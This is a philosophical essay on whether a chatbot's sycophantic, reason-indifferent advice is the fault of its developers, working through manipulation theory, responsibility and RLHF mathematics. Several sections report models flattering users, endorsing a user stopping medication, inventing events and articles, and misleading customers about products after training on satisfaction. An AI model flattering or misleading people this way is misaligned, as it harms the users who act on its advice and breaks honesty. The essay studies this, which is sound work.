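# Whether a trained model's indifference to reasons is the carelessness of its developers

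## Indifference to reasons, and the proposal to locate it in the developer

A chatbot can change what people think and do without giving them good reasons. Some philosophers count this as manipulation, which makes it hard to say who is at fault, since few people believe that a computer program has intentions. One answer is that the fault lies with the people and companies who chose how to train the program and when to release it, and that the program's indifference to reasons is really their carelessness.

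Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his plan to put his savings into a shop. The plan has an obvious flaw, because the sales it assumes would require more customers than walk down the street in a day. The chatbot replies that the idea is bold and original and that he should trust his instincts. It says this because, during training, answers that praised people's ideas won more approval than answers that pointed out flaws. Nobody told it to praise this plan, and nobody who worked on the system has heard of the man or his shop.

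Something close to this happened in late April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*, a Reddit user said ChatGPT had praised their idea for a gag product, excrement on a stick, as genius and worth a $30,000 investment. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists more serious reports, including a reply that endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication. A model's tendency to flatter or agree with users whether or not that is warranted is usually called sycophancy.

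### Klenk's account of manipulation

In *Rethinking Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2024) defines manipulation as influence that aims at some effect on a person, by means that were not chosen in order to reveal reasons to that person. An honest adviser who wanted the man to drop his plan would look for a way to show him the trouble with his sales figures, while a manipulator would use whatever worked. The definition doesn't require lying, secrecy or a wish to harm.

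"Revealing reasons" covers more than argument. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk counts a means of influence as reason-revealing if it helps a person to recognise the reasons there are and so act on them, and he allows that a picture or a display of emotion can do this. So praise is not suspect in itself, since an adviser's enthusiasm may help the owner of a sound plan to see that it is sound. Good arguments can also be used to manipulate. Klenk describes a politician who cares nothing for the environment, finds that voters do, and wins office with good arguments for protecting it. On his view, she manipulates the voters because she chose the arguments for their effect.

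An influence is reason-indifferent when it is selected because of its effect and not because it shows the person good reasons. Reading a chatbot's reply therefore will not settle whether it is reason-indifferent, since that depends on why the chatbot produced this reply and not another.

To detect indifference to reasons in practice, Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, suggests comparing what the system produced with what it would have produced had its aim been to reveal reasons to this user. In the shop case the two clearly differ, since a reply meant to reveal reasons would have mentioned the customers. Klenk offers this only as an initial idea, and it can miss cases. Had the plan been a good one, the two replies might have matched by luck, much as the politician's speeches match those of a sincere environmentalist. In his earlier paper, Klenk holds that a genuine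 persuader would have switched methods had the first one not revealed reasons, which suggests a further test for a chatbot, varying the plan it is shown. If it gives sound and hopeless plans the same praise, the merits of the plans do not explain that praise.

In the earlier *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk described a manipulator as someone who intends an effect but does not intend to reveal reasons. That definition is hard to apply to software, because most people doubt that software intends anything. Even where a company's executives have spoken frankly about wanting to capture attention, Klenk thinks the link between their intentions and the influence on a particular user is tenuous. He therefore now treats the aim as a function. A subscription page that makes cancelling difficult has the function of keeping customers, and this explains its design even if no one person intended it. His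 most useful example here is software that tests versions of a web page and automatically adopts the winner. The site's owner wants sales, and the winning version happens to contain a trick that wears people down, although nobody chose the trick.

The functional reading still excludes accidents. A very tall man may intimidate people just by standing there, but intimidation does not explain his height. Training, however, favoured the chatbot's praise because of its effect on people. That effect was winning their approval, and nothing in the process favoured getting them to open shops. On Klenk's account the reply is manipulative as a way of pleasing the man, and the loss of his savings would be a by-product.

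Klenk's account does not settle questions of fault, for two reasons. He does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition, and he suspects that parents often manipulate small children permissibly. He also admits that his account risks counting every generative AI system as manipulative, which would remove the distinction between legitimate and illegitimate uses.

### From "careless" to "indifferent"

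Klenk first called manipulative influence "careless", and in *Interpersonal Manipulation* he called it "negligent", which he introduced as a term of art. He later gave up "carelessness" because it made readers think of lazy people, while the typical manipulator is a clever, careful schemer. Such a person may be diligent about everything except whether his victim sees any reasons, and "indifference" refers only to that lack of concern.

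The change of word matters for developers. If manipulation were careless influence in the everyday sense, a manipulative chatbot would be evidence that someone had done sloppy work, but a chatbot's indifference to reasons is not evidence of that. One team could build a measure of user approval with great skill, check it every week, and end up with a system that praises hopeless plans because the team did its job well. Another team could try hard to prevent flattery and fail. Anyone who alleges carelessness therefore has to show separately that a person or organisation was at fault. The fault could be disregard, which means not caring whether users get good reasons, or negligence, which means caring but taking fewer precautions than one had a duty to take. The team with the weekly checks might well be guilty of disregard, even though its work was not sloppy.

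### How a chatbot is made, and where people choose

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. With the first stage filled in, the sequence is roughly as follows.

1. Pretraining. The developer, meaning whoever trains the model, has it predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. People choose what goes into the collection. They do not choose what the model picks up from any given page.
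2. Fine-tuning on example answers. The developer trains the model to imitate good responses, which OpenAI takes both from human writers and from existing models. People decide what a good response looks like and who gets to write one.
3. Reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a reward signal scores them, and an automatic procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. People choose the reward signals and how much each one counts. Some signals rest on preference data, that is, records of which answers raters or users liked better.
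4. Testing. OpenAI runs the candidate model on fixed sets of questions, has its own experts converse with it, checks it for safety, and then tries it on a small number of users. People choose what to measure and which results would stop a release.
5. Release. Somebody decides to ship. A deployer then puts the model into a product; for ChatGPT, developer and deployer are the same company.

The shop owner's praise comes mainly from the third step. OpenAI says that when it sets the rewards, it considers several things, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April 2025 update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and OpenAI acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term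 feedback". People decide what to reward, and training then favours whatever answers earn the reward, so a model can learn to praise bad plans without anyone specifying that it should.

Training also rewarded correctness, so we can't assume that everything such a model produces is indifferent to reasons. The model may give an answer because it is accurate, because it is pleasing, or through some mixture of the two, and which it is depends partly on the mathematics of the reward. In a February 2024 paper on generative AI, Klenk wrote that applications like ChatGPT could not yet tune their output towards goals other than predicting text, and that systems optimising for an effect on the user were still to come. This is out of date, because by April 2025, on OpenAI's own account, its training rewarded user approval, among other things.

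### The designer proposal

The proposal to locate the fault in the developer appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), as revised on 31 March 2026. The entry describes an algorithm that tries out content, notifications and page designs and keeps whatever raises some target behaviour, such as buying a product or voting for a candidate. The algorithm could easily settle on influences that we would call manipulation if a person had chosen them, which raises the question of whether they are also manipulation when an algorithm chooses them.

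One could drop the requirement of intent and say that an algorithm can manipulate, or keep the requirement and say that it can't. According to the entry, many readers will probably dislike both replies. Some philosophers hold that only beings with intentions manipulate in the full sense, while machines manipulate in a looser sense or exert influences that merely resemble manipulation. On Klenk's view, an algorithm manipulates to the extent that the way it operates shows no concern for how its influence works. The last option returns to the designer's state of mind but requires less than intent. An algorithm is manipulative "when and because the designer did not take sufficient care" to keep it from dealing with users in manipulative ways.

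The encyclopedia credits nobody with this idea and gives no argument for it. The idea resembles the philosopher Marcia Baron's view of manipulation between people, which the same entry reports. Baron thinks a person can manipulate by aiming to get her way while being reckless about how she gets it, even if she is unaware of having that aim. If recklessness is enough between two people, one could easily extend this to say that insufficient care is enough in someone who builds a machine to influence thousands. The proposal is also attractive because it attributes the indifference to developers, who certainly have mental states.

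The designer proposal runs into difficulty as a definition of manipulation. It explains manipulative algorithms by a failure to prevent "manipulative ways of interacting", so it needs a prior account of which ways are manipulative. Klenk's account could serve, but then the designer's lack of care is no longer needed to explain what makes the influence manipulative. Two chatbots might give the shop owner the same praise, word for word, because praise had won approval. One developer ran no tests for flattery, while the other ran the best tests available and missed it. By the designer proposal, only the first chatbot manipulates him, although neither reply was selected for showing him anything about his plan. A defender could accept this result, but it seems more plausible that both replies are the same kind of influence and that the developers differ in how much they are to blame. Read that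 way, the proposal is a claim about fault, and it is worth taking seriously as one.

### Whose fault, and three questions

The proposal speaks of "the designer" as if there were only one. The steps above involve a great many people, and an accuser has at least five places to look:

- The model. It produced the praise, and Klenk is willing to say that a system itself functions manipulatively. That classifies what the system does. It does not make the system something one could sensibly blame.
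- Individual developers, for example the engineer who proposed the approval signal or the one who set its weight. Each controlled a setting, and perhaps neither could see what the settings would do together.
- The company, which sets the goals, pays for the tests and decides on release. It might be at fault even if no single employee is.
- Raters and users. Their approval taught the model to flatter, though each of them may only have pressed a button under an answer they honestly liked.
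- No one. The man received bad advice, and perhaps nobody who contributed to it did anything for which blame would be fair.

Choosing among these requires asking separately what caused the output, whose attitude, if anyone's, it reflects, and who is to blame for it, because the answers can differ. Users who liked warm replies helped cause the praise the shop owner received, but it would be odd to say that the praise reflected their indifference to whether he saw reasons, since they had never considered him. It would more plausibly reflect the indifference of a manager who knew that the approval signal rewarded flattery and did not mind. Blame depends on further conditions, chiefly what a person could control and foresee, and someone who was not indifferent can still meet them.

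*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) explicitly draws one of these distinctions. It uses a notion of intent to pick out systems that reliably act on incentives to manipulate, and adds that this use of the word implies nothing about a system's moral status and does not absolve its designers. OpenAI, writing about its own flattering model, said that interpreting user feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". That statement accepts responsibility for the result, but it does not establish whether the company had shown disregard, negligence, or neither.

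## When a model's indifference counts as a developer's carelessness

Someone who says that a chatbot's indifference to reasons is really its developer's carelessness could mean any of three things.

- Identity. The indifference in the output is nothing but the developer's own indifference. The model is an instrument, and the only attitude involved belongs to people.
- Inheritance. The developer did not care whether users got good reasons, and therefore chose an objective that trained the model to please them. The model's indifference is a separate thing, and the developer's disregard explains it.
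- Negligence. The developer did care, but took less precaution against reason-indifferent answers than it owed to its users.

Suppose a company's internal messages show that a team worried for months about its model flattering people. The messages would refute inheritance, at least for that team. The team could still have been negligent, since people who worry about a danger can do too little about it. If the model flattered people anyway, the messages would also count against identity.

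### Two cases against identity

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to help people think. It tells its raters to reward answers that find the weak point in a plan, pays them to check the arithmetic, and tests the model on hundreds of business plans, some sound and some hopeless. The raters follow these instructions, but without noticing it, they give slightly higher scores to answers that open warmly. The model does well on the test plans, which are all formal documents. But when the shop owner describes his plan in a few excited sentences, the model's reply is that he should trust his instincts. Suppose also that no reasonable team would have thought to test for this.

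The model's praise is reason-indifferent because it results from the raters' liking for warmth, not from the merits of the plan. But nobody at the company was indifferent to whether the man saw the problem with his sales figures, so the model's indifference can't simply be the developer's.

Imagine a company that cares only about growth. To save money, its managers train their chatbot with a free scoring system from a university group. The system rewards answers for showing people the considerations that bear on their question, but nobody at the company has read its description. The resulting chatbot tells the shop owner that his street doesn't have enough customers, and it would have answered differently if his figures had been sound. Its answer depends on the relevant reasons even though the company disregards them completely.

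If the growth company had trained its model on the approval of a thousand accountants who dislike flattery, the model might also have mentioned the customers, but only because doing so pleased the accountants. Klenk's politician similarly used good arguments because they won votes. The borrowed scoring system avoids this problem because it selects answers for the reasons they show.

A defender of identity could restrict the claim to models whose developers really are indifferent. But if the developer's attitude must be present and must have shaped the model, the defender is now claiming that the model inherited its indifference. The defender could also insist that a careful developer must have been careless somewhere, given how the model turned out, but a flattering model is not by itself evidence of careless work.

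The victim also seems to have the same complaint whoever or whatever influenced him. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, asks readers to imagine a version of *Othello* in which Iago turns out to be a cyborg. Whatever was wrong with the way Othello came to believe that his wife was unfaithful would still be wrong. We can know that without knowing who built the cyborg or what they cared about, but we would need to know both before blaming them.

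### Whose disregard for truth?

Philosophers have already had a similar argument about truth. In *On Bullshit* (1986), Harry Frankfurt used the word for speech by someone who does not care whether what he says is true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied it to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), where they urged people to stop calling a chatbot's false statements "hallucinations". Two years earlier, Klenk had thought manipulation was more like bullshit than lying, because a manipulator fails to care about reasons in the way a bullshitter fails to care about truth.

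The parallel isn't perfect. A chatbot concerned only with truth could still tell the shop owner, truthfully, that no other shop on his street sells what he plans to sell, and leave out how few people walk past.

Hicks and his co-authors distinguish hard bullshit, where the speaker means to mislead people about his agenda, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They are sure that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. They argue that if it has no intentions, it does not intend to convey truths, and if it does have intentions, they are to produce convincing, human-like text. They admit that a rock doesn't care about truth either, but reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text, and that people designed it in a way that makes attempts at bullshit succeed.

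That reply concerns the designers, and other passages concern the users. A student who hands in a generated essay may not care whether it is true, and on this view the student is the bullshitter and ChatGPT is the machine he uses. The paper therefore finds a disregard for truth in the program, in its users and, through the design, in its makers. It doesn't have to choose among them, as anyone assigning fault would, because it aims to show only that the output counts as bullshit.

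*AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, published in Scientific American, warns that people who attribute agency to programs may shift blame away from the programmers and users. The warning is sensible, but calling the program a bullshitter carries some of the same risk. The article also says that a bullshitter "just doesn't care" and that ChatGPT cannot care. We blame people for not caring because they could have cared, so a program that can't care is a poor candidate for that kind of blame.

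Fisher (2024) doubts that "indifferent" can describe a mindless machine if indifference is a state of mind. Even if indifference is just the absence of an attitude, she thinks a bullshitter has to say something, which normally requires an intention to communicate. Wind in the trees, for example, may make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet.

Fisher's solution is to judge a program by its procedure. It engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a request for facts with a claim it has not assessed for truth or falsity. In October 2023 she asked ChatGPT to describe the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond. She knew of no such event, but ChatGPT described one, with photographers and a good-natured smile. A month later, ChatGPT answered the same request by saying there was no record of it. Fisher could not tell what had changed, and she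 notes that other users could still obtain false accounts. She argues that a developer could make a model check its claims against outside sources, and that such a model would no longer be bullshitting.

This brings the question closer to something a developer controls. We can ask whether anything in the shop owner's chatbot made its praise depend on the plan, but the answer doesn't settle whether the developer was at fault. Fisher allows that a program can stop bullshitting while relying on bad sources, because she requires only some attempt at checking. A company could therefore add a worthless check and still be negligent. Another company might have no check and not be at fault, because nobody yet knew how to build one.

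Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a language model cannot be to blame for what it produces. Blame requires someone who can take an action as his own and answer for it. A person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure can't do this, unlike a person who deceives a friend. A language model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is and draws one, and Keshet denies that a random draw is a choice. He also holds that the model's sentences, like a thermometer's reading, have meaning only for people. A thermometer that shows 22°C on a freezing day has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake.

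The thermometer example is a further reason to doubt that a model's indifference is its developer's carelessness. People give a thermometer's reading its meaning, but a wrong reading is not a false belief held by the manufacturer. A chatbot's praise for the shop could likewise get its meaning from people without expressing anything its developer thought about it. Keshet concludes that responsibility remains with designers, deployers, users and institutions, but his argument supports only the weaker claim that if anyone is responsible, it is one of them. Whether any of them is responsible depends on what they did.

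Others, including David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025), would rather judge a model's answers than the process behind them, and Wyatt sets out their reasons in *Output first*. Developers tune some models for correctness, and those models seem to track truth to some extent, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent. Wyatt describes asking ChatGPT for five recent articles on a topic in philosophy and getting five that did not exist. Claude, another chatbot, wrote a referee's report on one of his drafts and found real flaws. Hicks and his co-authors have to count both answers as bullshit, while someone who judges only the answers can say that the list was bullshit and the report was not.

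Wyatt doesn't think these reasons are decisive, and if we judged fault by outputs alone, we would blame the wrong company, because the careful developer's model gave a bad answer and the growth company's gave a good one. Wyatt's idea of a bullshit-conducive process, one that produces bullshit more often than not, is more useful here. Before releasing a model, a developer can estimate how often the model gives bad answers, and what the developer could have learned that way bears on what it could foresee.

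In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) argues that the charge against ChatGPT fails even on its own terms, drawing on theories of what artefacts are for. These theories differ on whether the shop owner's praise has the function of winning approval. For the philosopher Larry Wright, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there, so the praise has that function whether or not anyone planned it. Klenk's account is close to Wright's. Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas tie an artefact's function to people's plans for using it, and nobody planned for the praise.

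In their chapter *Manipulative Machines*, Jessica Pepp and her co-authors look for a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention, but they admit that simply dropping the requirement makes the definition too broad. In their example, recounted in Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, another person's behaviour suddenly fills Daniel with a desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of an old relationship. The effect bypasses his rational decision-making, yet the other person has not manipulated him. On Klenk's account, this isn't manipulation either, provided that the behaviour did not occur because of its effect on Daniel.

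The chapter tentatively favours changing the concept of manipulation so that it makes better sense of machines. If concepts can be revised this way, someone might propose defining a model's indifference as its developer's carelessness, so that blame always falls on a human being. But this definition would count even a careful developer as careless, and we don't need it to avoid blaming the program.

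### What inheritance would have to show

Inheritance fares better, because it allows either the developer's attitude or the model's indifference to occur without the other. It also resembles the familiar case of a landlord who doesn't want to deal with complaints, so he writes a letter rejecting all of them and has it sent to every tenant who complains. If a tenant he has never heard of complains about a leaking ceiling, the letter she gets still shows his disregard for her, because he wrote it to avoid considering any tenant's complaint.

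For a chatbot, the claim requires that somebody's disregard explains the choice of objective and that the objective explains the answers. There is some evidence for the second part. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces a "Bullshit Index", which measures a model's indifference to truth, and reports that training on human feedback correlates with greater indifference. Such training also correlates with more frequent and more harmful paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. The remark about the shop having no competitors would be an example. A correlation does not prove that the training caused the change, but we would expect to see one if it did.

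*The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further and describes a "structural indifference" in training on human preferences. It argues that raters reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, so "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the score pushes the model towards truth. This is too strong as a general description. OpenAI says it also rewards correctness, and a rater who looks things up will prefer true answers, so truth can affect even a score that only records what raters like.

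Neither paper shows that anyone's disregard explains the objective. *The Polite Liar* describes this kind of training as codifying "indifference as policy", and a policy does suggest that someone adopted it. But a team might reward satisfaction because it wrongly believes that people are satisfied when they have understood something. Its model could be just as indifferent as one built by people who never thought about users. Showing that a model inherited its indifference from its developers would require evidence of what they knew about the objective, which alternatives they rejected, and why.

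### Tracing and the drunk driver

Even if the model inherited its indifference from the developer, that does not by itself show that the developer is to blame for what the model told the shop owner, which happened later and without the developer's involvement. Philosophers usually explain this kind of blame with the example of a drunk driver.

A man drives to a pub, drinks six pints, drives off and hits a cyclist. By the time he saw her he was too drunk to brake, so he had no control over the collision when it happened. We blame him all the same, because he was sober when he started drinking and knew that he would have to drive home. Tracing means grounding responsibility for a later outcome in an earlier choice like his. (Writers on meaningful human control use the word for a related requirement, a link from a system to a human who understands it.)

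Tracing requires four conditions. There must be an earlier choice, and a man who has a stroke at the wheel made no such choice. The driver must have controlled that choice, which he did not if somebody spiked his lemonade. He must have been able to foresee the risk. And the outcome must be of the kind that made the choice risky. Suppose the drunk man gets home safely, stops on the pavement to apologise to the cyclist for his driving, and a balcony falls on her. His drinking is part of the reason she was standing there, but falling balconies are not among the risks that make drinking before driving dangerous.

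The drunk driver lost control of himself, and tracing explains how he can still be to blame for what he did in that state. The developer did not lose control of itself. It made and released a model, so it is more like someone who sells a car with bad brakes. The same conditions apply, but foresight is harder for the developer, because a driver knows roughly what drink does to people, while a developer may have little idea what a new reward signal will do to a model.

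### How much must one foresee?

Manuel Vargas raised the problem of foresight in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). In his best-known example, Jeff is a middle-aged manager who lays off some employees in a rude and callous way. Being a jerk now comes naturally to him, so tracing his blame means going back to an earlier choice. As a teenager, Jeff noticed that jerks were popular with girls and deliberately made himself into one. But a boy of fifteen could hardly have foreseen that this would affect how he dismissed people from a company he had never heard of. Vargas thinks the choices that form our habits and characters often come long before we could know what they will lead to, so tracing supports much less blame than people suppose.

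John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that this asks for too much detail. Young Jeff could not have foreseen those layoffs at that company, but he could have foreseen that a jerk would treat some people badly. They think a broad description is enough. Similarly, a drunk driver can be responsible for hitting a cyclist without having foreseen which cyclist he would hit.

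The reply seems right about Jeff, and it matters a good deal for developers, since nobody who trained the chatbot could have foreseen one particular man and his shop. They might have foreseen that rewarding approval would lead the model to praise people who needed criticism. But broad descriptions are easy to abuse, because every developer can foresee that its model will sometimes mislead somebody. If that were enough, the foresight condition would exclude nobody, and it would treat the careful developer the same as the growth company.

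A workable standard describes the risk broadly enough that the developer could have foreseen it, and narrowly enough that foreseeing it would have suggested something to do. A developer who foresees only that "the model may mislead someone" has no particular precaution to take, but one who foresees that "rewarding approval may teach the model to praise bad plans" can give the model bad plans and see what it does. The careful developer foresaw that risk and ran that test, but missed the narrower risk that the model would behave differently when people described their plans informally. By stipulation, no reasonable team would have thought of that.

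Matt King, in *Traction without Tracing* (2014), doubts that we need tracing, a special principle that carries responsibility forward to a moment when the drunk driver had no control. He thinks we can explain the driver's responsibility the way we explain other reckless and negligent conduct. The driver was at fault for taking an unreasonable risk while he was still in control.

King's approach explains the case of the growth company well. The company was careless as soon as its managers decided not to find out what they were training their model to do, even though the model turned out well and there is no bad outcome to trace. The dispute matters less for a developer whose model does harm, because King still has to ask what the developer chose, what it could have known and whether the risk was reasonable, which are nearly the same questions the other side asks. The outcome matters mainly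 for whether anyone is answerable to the shop owner for the advice he got.

### When ignorance excuses

The conditions so far depend on what people could have foreseen. Gideon Rosen argues in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004) that people are not to blame just because they could have foreseen something. He starts from a principle that most people accept: if someone does wrong because he didn't know better, he is to blame for it only if he is to blame for not knowing.

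Suppose an engineer adds an approval signal without realising that it rewards flattery. By Rosen's principle, she is to blame for the result only if she is to blame for her ignorance. Since ignorance isn't an act, that blame must come from an earlier failure to investigate, such as a test she didn't run. But perhaps she didn't realise the test was necessary. Then she is to blame for omitting it only if she is to blame for that ignorance too, which would require a still earlier failure. The series ends in blame only if, at some point, someone knew she ought to investigate and decided not to. Rosen thinks we can seldom be confident that this happened, and so can seldom be confident in blaming anyone.

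He applies the argument to moral ignorance as well. He thinks an ancient slaveholder whose whole society took slavery for granted might be blameless for not seeing that it was wrong. By the same argument, a manager who sincerely thought that an assistant owes people nothing but a pleasant experience would escape blame, unless he came to that opinion through some culpable failure. This is hard to accept, because such a manager clearly shows disregard. He doesn't care whether users get good reasons, and part of the complaint against him is that he never thought he should.

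In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher argues that we can blame people for inadvertent failures. In one of his examples, a mother leaves the family dog in her van on a hot day while she collects her children from school. She spends hours sorting out a muddle about a punishment and forgets the dog, who collapses from the heat. She never decided to ignore a danger, but Sher thinks she is still responsible. Given what she knew, she should have realised that the dog was in danger, and her failure to realise it came from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make her who she is.

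Rosen's defenders can answer that the mother forgot the dog because she was absorbed in her children's troubles, which is hardly a vice, and that she had no way to make herself remember. The lapse may have been hers without her deserving blame for it. This objection has some force for private people who forget things, but less for someone who has taken on a job that includes looking for trouble. An engineer who agrees to check a model for flattery knows from the start that she has to do it. If she skips the work, Rosen's series may soon end with a person who knew what she was supposed to do. Developers can best rely on Rosen's argument when a risk is so new that nobody had reason to assign anyone to look for it.

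It seems reasonable, then, to judge developers by what they could have learned from inquiries they had a duty to make. Readers persuaded by Rosen should apply a stricter standard, under which a developer is at fault only if someone knew an inquiry was due and decided against it. Fewer developers will be at fault under that standard, and the judgment will depend more on internal records.

### Four questions to ask of a choice

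A developer can't excuse flattery that it welcomed in a model by saying that every reward signal favours something besides good reasons, so some indifference to reasons was bound to get in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle influences on how people choose. In its example, Jones is travelling to a job interview on a train so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into one another, and he takes advantage of this to bump a rival candidate out of the door just before it closes. Jones is not excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable. If the developer didn't welcome the flattery, one still has to ask how much of it a reasonable effort would have prevented.

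The questions apply to a particular choice by a particular person or organisation, such as a manager's decision to release a model.

1. Control. Who made the choice, and what else could they have done? If they had no real alternative, look for an earlier choice or another person.
2. Foresight. What risk could they have foreseen at the time, given what they knew and the inquiries they had a duty to make? The description of the risk has to be narrow enough to suggest a precaution.
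3. Outcome. Did the choice contribute to the answer that the user got, and was that answer an example of the foreseeable risk? If not, they may have been careless, but they are not to blame for this answer.
4. Care. Did they disregard whether users would get good reasons? If they did care, did they take less precaution than they owed? If the answer to both is no, they were not at fault, even if their choice is what made the model indifferent.

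## How the choice of objective makes outputs indifferent

An objective is what a training procedure is designed to maximise. If the objective includes approval from the people who judge the model's answers, and those people prefer praise even slightly, training can make praise the model's usual answer.

### From comparisons to a reward

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Training needs a score for each single answer, so the developer uses the comparisons to train a second model, known as a reward model, whose scores predict which answers raters will choose. The usual rule for turning two scores into a prediction is the Bradley-Terry model:

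P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two answers, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. Suppose a candid answer that mentions the missing customers has a reward of 0.55, and a flattering one that tells the shop owner to trust his instincts has a reward of 0.70. The gap is 0.15, so raters would choose the flattering answer about 54% of the time.

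The comparisons don't record why a rater chose an answer. One rater may prefer the candid answer because it exposes the flaw and another because it is shorter, but the reward model learns the same thing from both. The raters' reasons affect the reward model only if they change which answers the raters choose.

### From the reward to the trained model

A model trained only to raise the reward may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which here is the model after fine-tuning on example answers. The objective becomes:

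average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities are from the old ones and is zero when they are identical. The developer sets β, and a smaller β makes it cheaper to move. For each prompt, the model that does best on this objective gives an answer y the probability

new(y) = old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

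where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. We can call the right-hand side of the formula the target. The KL penalty is the average of log(new(y)/old(y)) over the new model's answers, so the objective can be rearranged as β log Z − β × KL(new model ‖ target). The first term is the same for every new model, while the second is at most zero and equals zero only when the new model matches the target.

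*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) proposes treating the formula as a way of updating beliefs, in which the starting model is like a prior opinion about which answers are good and the reward is like new evidence. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the comparisons, using a method introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). That doesn't avoid the problem because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the method is derived from the same formula. The reward is still there, implicit in how far the probabilities move.

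Real training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows two ways a reason, such as the flaw in the shop owner's plan, can affect the answer. The starting model may already be less likely to praise a flawed plan, or the reward may be lower for an answer that ignores the flaw. If raters approve of praise regardless of the plan, the answer depends on the plan only through the starting model.

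### The shop owner's answer in numbers

The following figures are invented. Suppose the starting model gives the shop owner the candid answer 80% of the time and the flattering one 20% of the time. The rewards are 0.55 and 0.70 as before, and β is 0.05. The formula gives each answer a weight:

- Candid: 0.80 × exp(0.55/0.05) = 0.80 × exp(11)
- Flattering: 0.20 × exp(0.70/0.05) = 0.20 × exp(14)

Since exp(14) is about 20 times exp(11), the weights are 0.80 to 4.02, and the chance of flattery rises to about 83%. Raters favoured flattery by only 54 to 46, but dividing the small gap in reward by a small β makes it large. With β at 0.5, the same rewards would have raised the chance of flattery only to about 25%.

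If the developer adds a reward of 0.10 for candour, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and flattery falls to about 40%. A reward of 0.15 closes the gap, which returns flattery to the original 20%.

Suppose a second customer has a sound plan, which the starting model praises 80% of the time. Suppose also that raters like praise just as much as before, and that a crude candour reward goes to any answer that finds fault.

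| Reward for finding fault | Chance of praise for the hopeless plan | Chance of praise for the sound plan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, before any reward | 20% | 80% |
| None (approval only) | 83% | 99% |
| 0.10 | 40% | 92% |
| 0.15 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 17% |

Before training, the quality of the plan changed the chance of praise by 60 percentage points. After training on approval alone, the difference is about 15 points. The model can still tell the plans apart, but the reward for praise now matters more. The model in the last row is no better, because it finds fault with most sound plans and so is also largely indifferent to their merits. The reward has to depend on the plan if training is to make answers depend on it more than they did at the start.

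Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out such a correction in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They penalize only answers that agree with a user's false belief, and derive the smallest penalty that keeps training from increasing such agreement. In the shop example, that penalty is 0.15, and the model would then praise the hopeless plan 20% of the time and the sound one 99%. But the correction requires a way to detect both the agreement and the false belief, and training may exploit errors in that detection.

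People at the company choose β, the signals and their weights. Nobody sets the 83% directly; it results from these choices together with the starting model and a set of raters whose tendencies the company may not know well. OpenAI thinks something similar happened with GPT-4o, where several changes, including the thumbs-up signal, together weakened a primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

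### When satisfaction is the reward

The main experiment in *Machine Bullshit* resembles the shop example. It uses 1,200 shopping scenarios in which an assistant may know a product's features but the customer sees only the price. The researchers made three versions of each scenario: the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, the product lacked it, or the assistant had no information about it. They compared small open models before and after they were trained on customers' immediate satisfaction.

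| What the assistant knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the facts made a difference of about 76 points to what Meta's Llama-3-8b claimed, and after training the difference was about 30 points. The researchers also asked the model multiple-choice questions about the feature to estimate what it took to be true. They concluded that it had not become much more confused about the facts and had mostly stopped reporting them. The share of answers with a top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The researchers estimated that paltering harmed the quality of customers' purchases nearly twice as much as before.

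The scenarios were the same before and after training, so the results are stronger evidence than a correlation would be that training on satisfaction can cause indifference to truth. But the researchers designed the scenarios so that honesty would often disappoint customers, who had no way to check what they heard. We can't infer from the results how often ordinary chatbots face those conditions.

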